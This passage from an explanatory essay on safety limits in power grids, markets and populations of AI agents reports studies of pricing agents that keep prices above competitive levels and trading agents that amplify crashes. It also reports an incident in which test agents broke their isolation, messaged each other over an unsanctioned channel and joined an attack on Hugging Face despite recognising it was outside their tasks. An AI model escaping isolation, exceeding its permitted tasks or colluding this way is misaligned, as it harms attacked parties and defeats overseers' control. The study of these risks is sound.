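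The cause remains contested here too. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the large investor's selling was a small part of the volume and that more than half of it took place while prices were recovering. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in the United States to fraud and *spoofing* (placing orders he intended to cancel). US authorities had alleged that his orders contributed to the imbalance on 6 May. The regulators' 2010 report did not raise this possibility.

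### Price bands on 24 August 2015

After 2010 the exchanges introduced price bands for individual securities, which are almost literally limits on the state. Trades may occur only within a set percentage of a *reference price*, usually the average price over the previous five minutes. For shares in large companies the band is normally 5% either way, and in 2015 it was twice as wide just after the opening. If the market for a security stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it halts for at least five minutes.

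On 24 August 2015, heavy stock market falls in Asia and Europe spread to New York before its market opened. E-mini futures fell by their overnight limit of 5%, and trading in them paused from 9:25 to 9:30. A limit had therefore taken effect before the worst disorder began, unlike in Spain. By 9:35 the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 was 7.8% below its previous close. A 7% fall in the index would have halted the whole market, but the index never fell that far, partly because its calculation used old prices for the many shares that had not yet started trading.

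*Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), by the SEC's staff, counts 1,278 trading halts in 471 securities that day, most of them in exchange-traded products. These products are mainly funds whose shares trade like a company's. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy the fund and sell the underlying shares when the fund is cheaper, and do the reverse when it is more expensive.

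Halts interfere with that trade. Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of ten shares, each last priced at 100. Seven now trade at 95, and three are halted at values that could be anywhere from 80 to 100. The fund is then worth between 90.5 and 96.5. A cautious trader will buy it only below 90.5, and can't sell the three halted shares to cover the risk. If the fund is halted too, nobody can buy it until it reopens. Several large funds fell by 20% or more that morning, far more than the shares they held.

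The bands also moved with the prices they were meant to restrain. Suppose a fund worth about 95 is halted and then reopens at 80 in a thin auction. The new band, at 10% either way, runs from 72 to 88. Buyers who push the price back towards 95 hit the upper edge at 88 and can trigger another halt, so the limit delays the return to a sensible price. A price that falls slowly enough can also pull the band down with it without triggering a halt, as slow drift did with the self-updating baseline.

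The SEC's staff did not name a single cause. They found that exchange-traded products suffered much more than company shares, and that similar-looking funds fared very differently. Halts alone do not explain that difference. The exchanges later changed how they set the bands at the opening and how halted securities reopen. These changes are fair evidence that the exchanges saw a fault in the rules, but they do not show how much of the disorder the rules caused.

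### Where limits contained the damage

Protective limits helped a great deal in these events. Devices disconnected the lines to France when Iberia lost synchronism, and others cut the link to Morocco when the frequency dropped. The rest of Europe suffered no significant disturbance, and France and Morocco could then help restart the Spanish grid. The five-second trading pause probably helped in 2010. Price bands would prevent most of that day's absurd trades, because no trade may take place outside them.

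Other limits triggered actions that corrected one quantity but worsened another. When the Spanish grid's frequency fell to 49.5 cycles per second, automatic systems began, as designed, to disconnect pumps and then customers to bring demand back in line with supply. But removing load also raises the voltage, and in this blackout generators were disconnecting because of high voltage. A barrier certificate for the whole grid would have needed a model that included these automatic responses and the protection settings that nobody had collected.

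Investigators studied these events because they went badly, so the reports cannot show how often a system in a similar state comes through unharmed. On the morning of 28 April, for example, slow oscillations crossed the grid at 10:30, 11:03 and 11:23 with no consequences. Between 11:04 and 11:09 the voltage rose by about 30 kV at some substations, and two railway transformers tripped although the transmission network was within its limits, but nothing further came of it. Red Eléctrica calls this a prelude to the later trips, but that connection is easier to see in hindsight. An alarm based on either the oscillations or the voltage rise would have sounded at least an hour too early, and perhaps also on many days without a blackout.

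Blackouts can also result from simply exceeding a limit. On 18 May 2025, three weeks after the Iberian collapse, North Macedonia lost its electricity supply. ENTSO-E (2026) concluded that the grid there had been running above its 420 kV limit until all the transformers between the 400 kV and 110 kV networks tripped. A set of forbidden voltages is enough to describe this hazard, and the grid was already in that set before the transformers tripped.

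## Experiments and incidents with populations of AI agents

Researchers can rerun a population of AI agents with one part changed, which they cannot do with a national power grid. An AI agent here is a program built on a language model. It receives information as text, responds with an action such as a price or an order, and then receives the result. Because researchers can record every action, they can check whether each agent followed its instructions and compare this with what happened to the group.

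### Sellers that keep prices high

When two shops sell identical goods and customers always buy from the cheaper one, each shop gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to cost. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, let agents set prices in such a market. The agents were Gemini 3 Flash (late 2025) and, in some runs, GPT-5.6 Terra (2026). Each unit cost 0.10 to supply, no price could exceed 0.36, and competition between two sellers should have lowered the price to about 0.13 or less.

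The outcome depended on how the experimenters connected the agents to the market. In one arrangement, each agent posted a price every period after reading the full history of prices, including its rival's. Over five runs of 300 periods, pairs of these agents kept prices so high that buyers received only 15% of the gains from trade. In another, each agent saw only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 periods it issued a list of probabilities, from which a simple program drew the prices. Pairs of these agents settled near the competitive price, and buyers received 95% of the gains.

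*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) also reported high prices in earlier experiments. The agents sold slightly different products, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92, and could communicate only through their prices. The experimenters tested two sets of instructions, both of which told each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. With the June 2023 version of GPT-4, prices ended above the competitive level under both sets, each tested in 21 runs of 300 periods. When the experimenters repeated the experiment with one of the sets in February 2026, using GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.79.

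These agents write plans for the next period, so researchers can test what drives prices. Fish and colleagues reset their runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which is causal evidence that concern about price wars helps keep prices up.

Each agent would have passed an individual check. Its instructions don't ask it to collude, it never contacts its rival, and it can earn its high profits with prices well below the maximum it was given. Testing an agent alone would also have revealed no problem. As the only seller, GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all 12 runs, which is what its owner wants.

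Testing agents in pairs isn't enough either. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that posted prices with one that issued probabilities every period, and the price stayed near the ceiling. When they added a second probability-issuing agent, the price fell to between 0.11 and 0.12. Similarly, robots can obey every pairwise distance rule and still deadlock, because rules for each pair don't determine what the group does. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these mixed markets only once, so the results show that these outcomes are possible but not how often they occur.

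### Traders that sell together

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how three 2026 models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) trade a single holding of shares. They then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that follow the measured decisions. In a crash the size of the one in 2010, 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%, with no attacker involved. In another test, all three models sold the entire holding after one fake headline, and 400 agents that did the same crashed the market in every run.

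Selling on bad news is a defensible decision for one trader, and it reduces that trader's exposure. A cap on how much each agent may hold would therefore have allowed every sale. So would a cap on the agents' total exposure, which falls as they sell. That cap would have helped only if it had been low enough beforehand to limit how much the agents could sell at once.

The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never triggered in 300 runs with the fake headline. Two other controls removed both the crash and the amplification: an automatic halt that freezes orders without waiting for the language model, and hard loss limits outside the model. So limits can work, at least in simulation, if they act on the right quantity quickly enough. Wang and Saxena also found that none of seven published trading designs with available code enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the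 model.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a case in which similar behaviour among agents helped. Each simulated market contained agents from one model family, traders who bought and sold at random, and a market maker. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (2025), Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026). As agents replaced random traders, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value.

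Random traders are a weak baseline, and these agents had accurate information about the gap between price and value. If all agents react alike, the price moves quickly towards the true value when their information is correct and away from it when they read a fake headline. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither shows how often each case would occur in real markets.

### Errors that pass from agent to agent

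Agents that work on a shared task can also pass on mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) plants an error in the instructions of the agent that starts the work and measures the fraction of agents that adopt it. In chains, where each agent hands its work to the next, the fraction rose in steps. In the paper's model, an agent that receives the same error in several messages is more likely to adopt it.

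Limiting how easily an error passes between each pair of agents doesn't limit its spread through the population. Suppose that, for every pair, the probability of one agent adopting an error from a single message by the other is at most 30%. In a chain with five hand-overs, the error then reaches the end at most once in about 400 attempts. But if an agent receives the error from three colleagues, and each message has an independent 30% chance of convincing it, it adopts the error with probability $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. If every agent that adopts the error sends it to four new agents, with the same 30% chance of convincing each, it convinces 1.2 of them on average, so the error tends to spread until no new agents are left.

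Measurements of single agents are still useful when combined with a map of which agents send work to which others. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how each agent responds to errors in its input and combines these responses to predict how strongly an error will spread through the system. It reports that the predictions capture the relative strength of the spread across several models and workflows. Such predictions would help an engineer choose between two designs, but setting a safety limit requires an absolute probability.

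*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) measures whether false statements multiply or disappear along a chain of agents. Half of its 500 baseline runs use two agents and half use three. Slow growth can go unnoticed in chains this short, just as a slowly growing disturbance can in a short line of cars. The paper's additional chains of five and seven agents are better suited to detecting slow growth.

### A shared preference that no single agent shows

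*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied how groups of agents settle on a name. In the simplest version, 24 agents meet in random pairs and each chooses the letter Q or M. Both gain 100 points if they choose the same letter and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and isn't told that it belongs to a group.

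The experimenters used four models from 2023 and 2024 and ran 40 populations of each. They also tested thousands of agents with empty memories, and in every model these agents' choices split almost evenly.

| Model | Populations that settled on M | Populations that settled on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B) | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 36 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 14 |

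Llama 3 agents with empty memories chose M slightly less than half the time, yet every population settled on M. The result for Claude is weaker evidence of a bias, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven about 8% of the time. The effect also depends on the letters. When Llama 3 agents chose between F and J, 24 populations settled on F and 16 on J, a split that could easily be due to chance.

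A new agent would have passed a check on its first choice, but a more thorough check could have found part of the cause. After failing to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, a Llama 3.1 agent chooses M 85% of the time. If the letters are swapped throughout its memory, it chooses Q only 45% of the time. The two percentages would be equal if the agent treated the letters alike. An agent that remembers five meetings has only 1,024 possible full memories, so a tester could try them all.

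Even these tests don't directly predict which option the group will choose, because how often each memory occurs depends on the other agents. Ashery and colleagues point out that a forecast based on Llama 3.1's second choices would be wrong. After one meeting, when every possible memory was equally likely, the agents chose Q slightly more often than M, yet every population settled on M.

The bias is a statistical property of many runs. It cannot be detected in a single run, because a population that settles on M has coordinated as its members should. A set of forbidden states for one population therefore cannot express the bias unless M itself is forbidden.

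A few agents that never change their choice can also overturn an established convention. With Llama 3, one such agent in a population of 48 could move the group from Q to M, but moving it from M to Q took six. With Claude, it took five out of 24 in either direction. The conventions were letters, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but does not measure harm.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case outside a planned multi-agent experiment involved agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills in July 2026. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later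 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR also found that the agents together reached milestones none could have reached alone.

The incident shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale, but it doesn't show that hazards arise when every agent obeys its rules, because agents also broke individual rules. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks. They would have failed a check that each agent stayed isolated and within its task, whereas the pricing and naming agents would have passed the corresponding checks.

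### What a barrier certificate would need

A barrier certificate for a population of agents needs a state, a model of how the state changes, and a forbidden set that someone can measure. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, the state would include up to 100 periods of market history and the two text files in which each agent keeps its plans and insights. The model of change would have to cover the language models' responses to every text those files could contain. These responses are partly random, so unless every possible response is safe, a certificate could at best guarantee safety only with some probability.

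Bichler and colleagues built a simpler model that could stand in for the language model in agents that issue probabilities. It keeps much of the previous price distribution, favours recently profitable prices and rarely tries higher ones. In simulations it reproduced the agents' final average price with a mean error of 0.020, on a scale from 0.10 to 0.36. But a proof about real agents needs a limit on the largest error, not the average. The simpler model also doesn't describe the price-posting agents, the ones that kept prices high.

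The forbidden set is easier to define for some hazards than for others. A market price above 0.20 can be measured directly, but collusion among agents has to be defined in terms of prices or other records before it can be measured.

Most published work that applies barrier functions to language models concerns the text produced by a single model. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses the model's hidden state, the numbers it computes internally while writing, as the state. Instead of a known forbidden set, it uses a classifier trained to score these numbers as safe or unsafe. A control barrier function built from the classifier steers the hidden state away from the unsafe region as the model writes. The paper reports far fewer unsafe answers and successful attacks, but its guarantees hold only if the learned barriers capture the intended safety property.

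*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) also concerns text generation. It uses a related tool, a barrier Lyapunov function, which typically grows without limit as the system approaches the edge of the permitted set. A guarantee of this kind could stop a pricing agent from writing something abusive, but a price of 1.79 is harmless as text and is a concern only because of its effect on the market.

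### Limits on totals and averages

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) treats the risks of interacting AI systems as a separate subject. It divides the failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and its risk factors include network effects and destabilising dynamics. The pricing experiments support the case for system-wide measures, since the same model led to competitive prices in one arrangement and high prices in another. Bichler and colleagues therefore recommend testing pricing systems with different opponents and information, instead of only examining their instructions.

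Engineers can add a population's total exposure, message rate or concentration to the state and limit it. This works very well for some totals and doesn't require a model of the agents. Suppose all messages pass through a gateway that refuses any message that would bring the last hour's total above 100. If $N$ is that total, then $B = N - 100$ never exceeds 0, whatever the agents write. But the proof covers only messages that pass through the gateway, and in July 2026 agents exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not sanctioned.

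Such a limit is itself a system-level measure, so the two positions overlap, but they differ on whether such limits are enough. The pricing experiment by Bichler and colleagues can test this because it records both the price and each seller's share of the profit. The table shows results from the last 100 periods of single runs with Gemini 3 Flash. Each period, "posting" agents set a price using the full history, and "probability" agents issue a distribution of prices.

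| Sellers | Market price | Largest share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| one posting, two probability, rivals' prices visible | 0.11–0.12 | 89% |
| one posting, one probability, rival's price visible | 0.36 | 66% |
| one posting, one probability, rival's price hidden from the latter | 0.26 | 71% |
| three posting | 0.26 | 42% |
| four posting | 0.36 | 25% |

A concentration limit that bars any seller from earning more than 70% of the profit wrongly rejects the market with the lowest price and accepts the one where four sellers share a monopoly price equally. A limit of 0.20 on the average price correctly accepts the lowest-priced market and rejects the other four. An aggregate limit can therefore detect this hazard, provided someone knows which aggregate to limit.

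The price limit doesn't show how the high prices arise. The pair of sellers held a steady high price when the rival's price was visible, but when it was hidden, the posting agent repeatedly raised its price and then cut it to win back customers. An average of 0.20 would also permit a market that charges 0.36 for 36% of the time and 0.11 for the rest, so some buyers would pay more than three times as much as others. Bichler and colleagues therefore want regulators to have the full sequence of prices.

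Setting the limit also requires knowing the cost. If the cost of each unit rose from 0.10 to 0.20, even a competitive market would soon exceed a limit of 0.20. A limit on the difference between price and cost would avoid this, but the regulator would need reliable information about every seller's costs.
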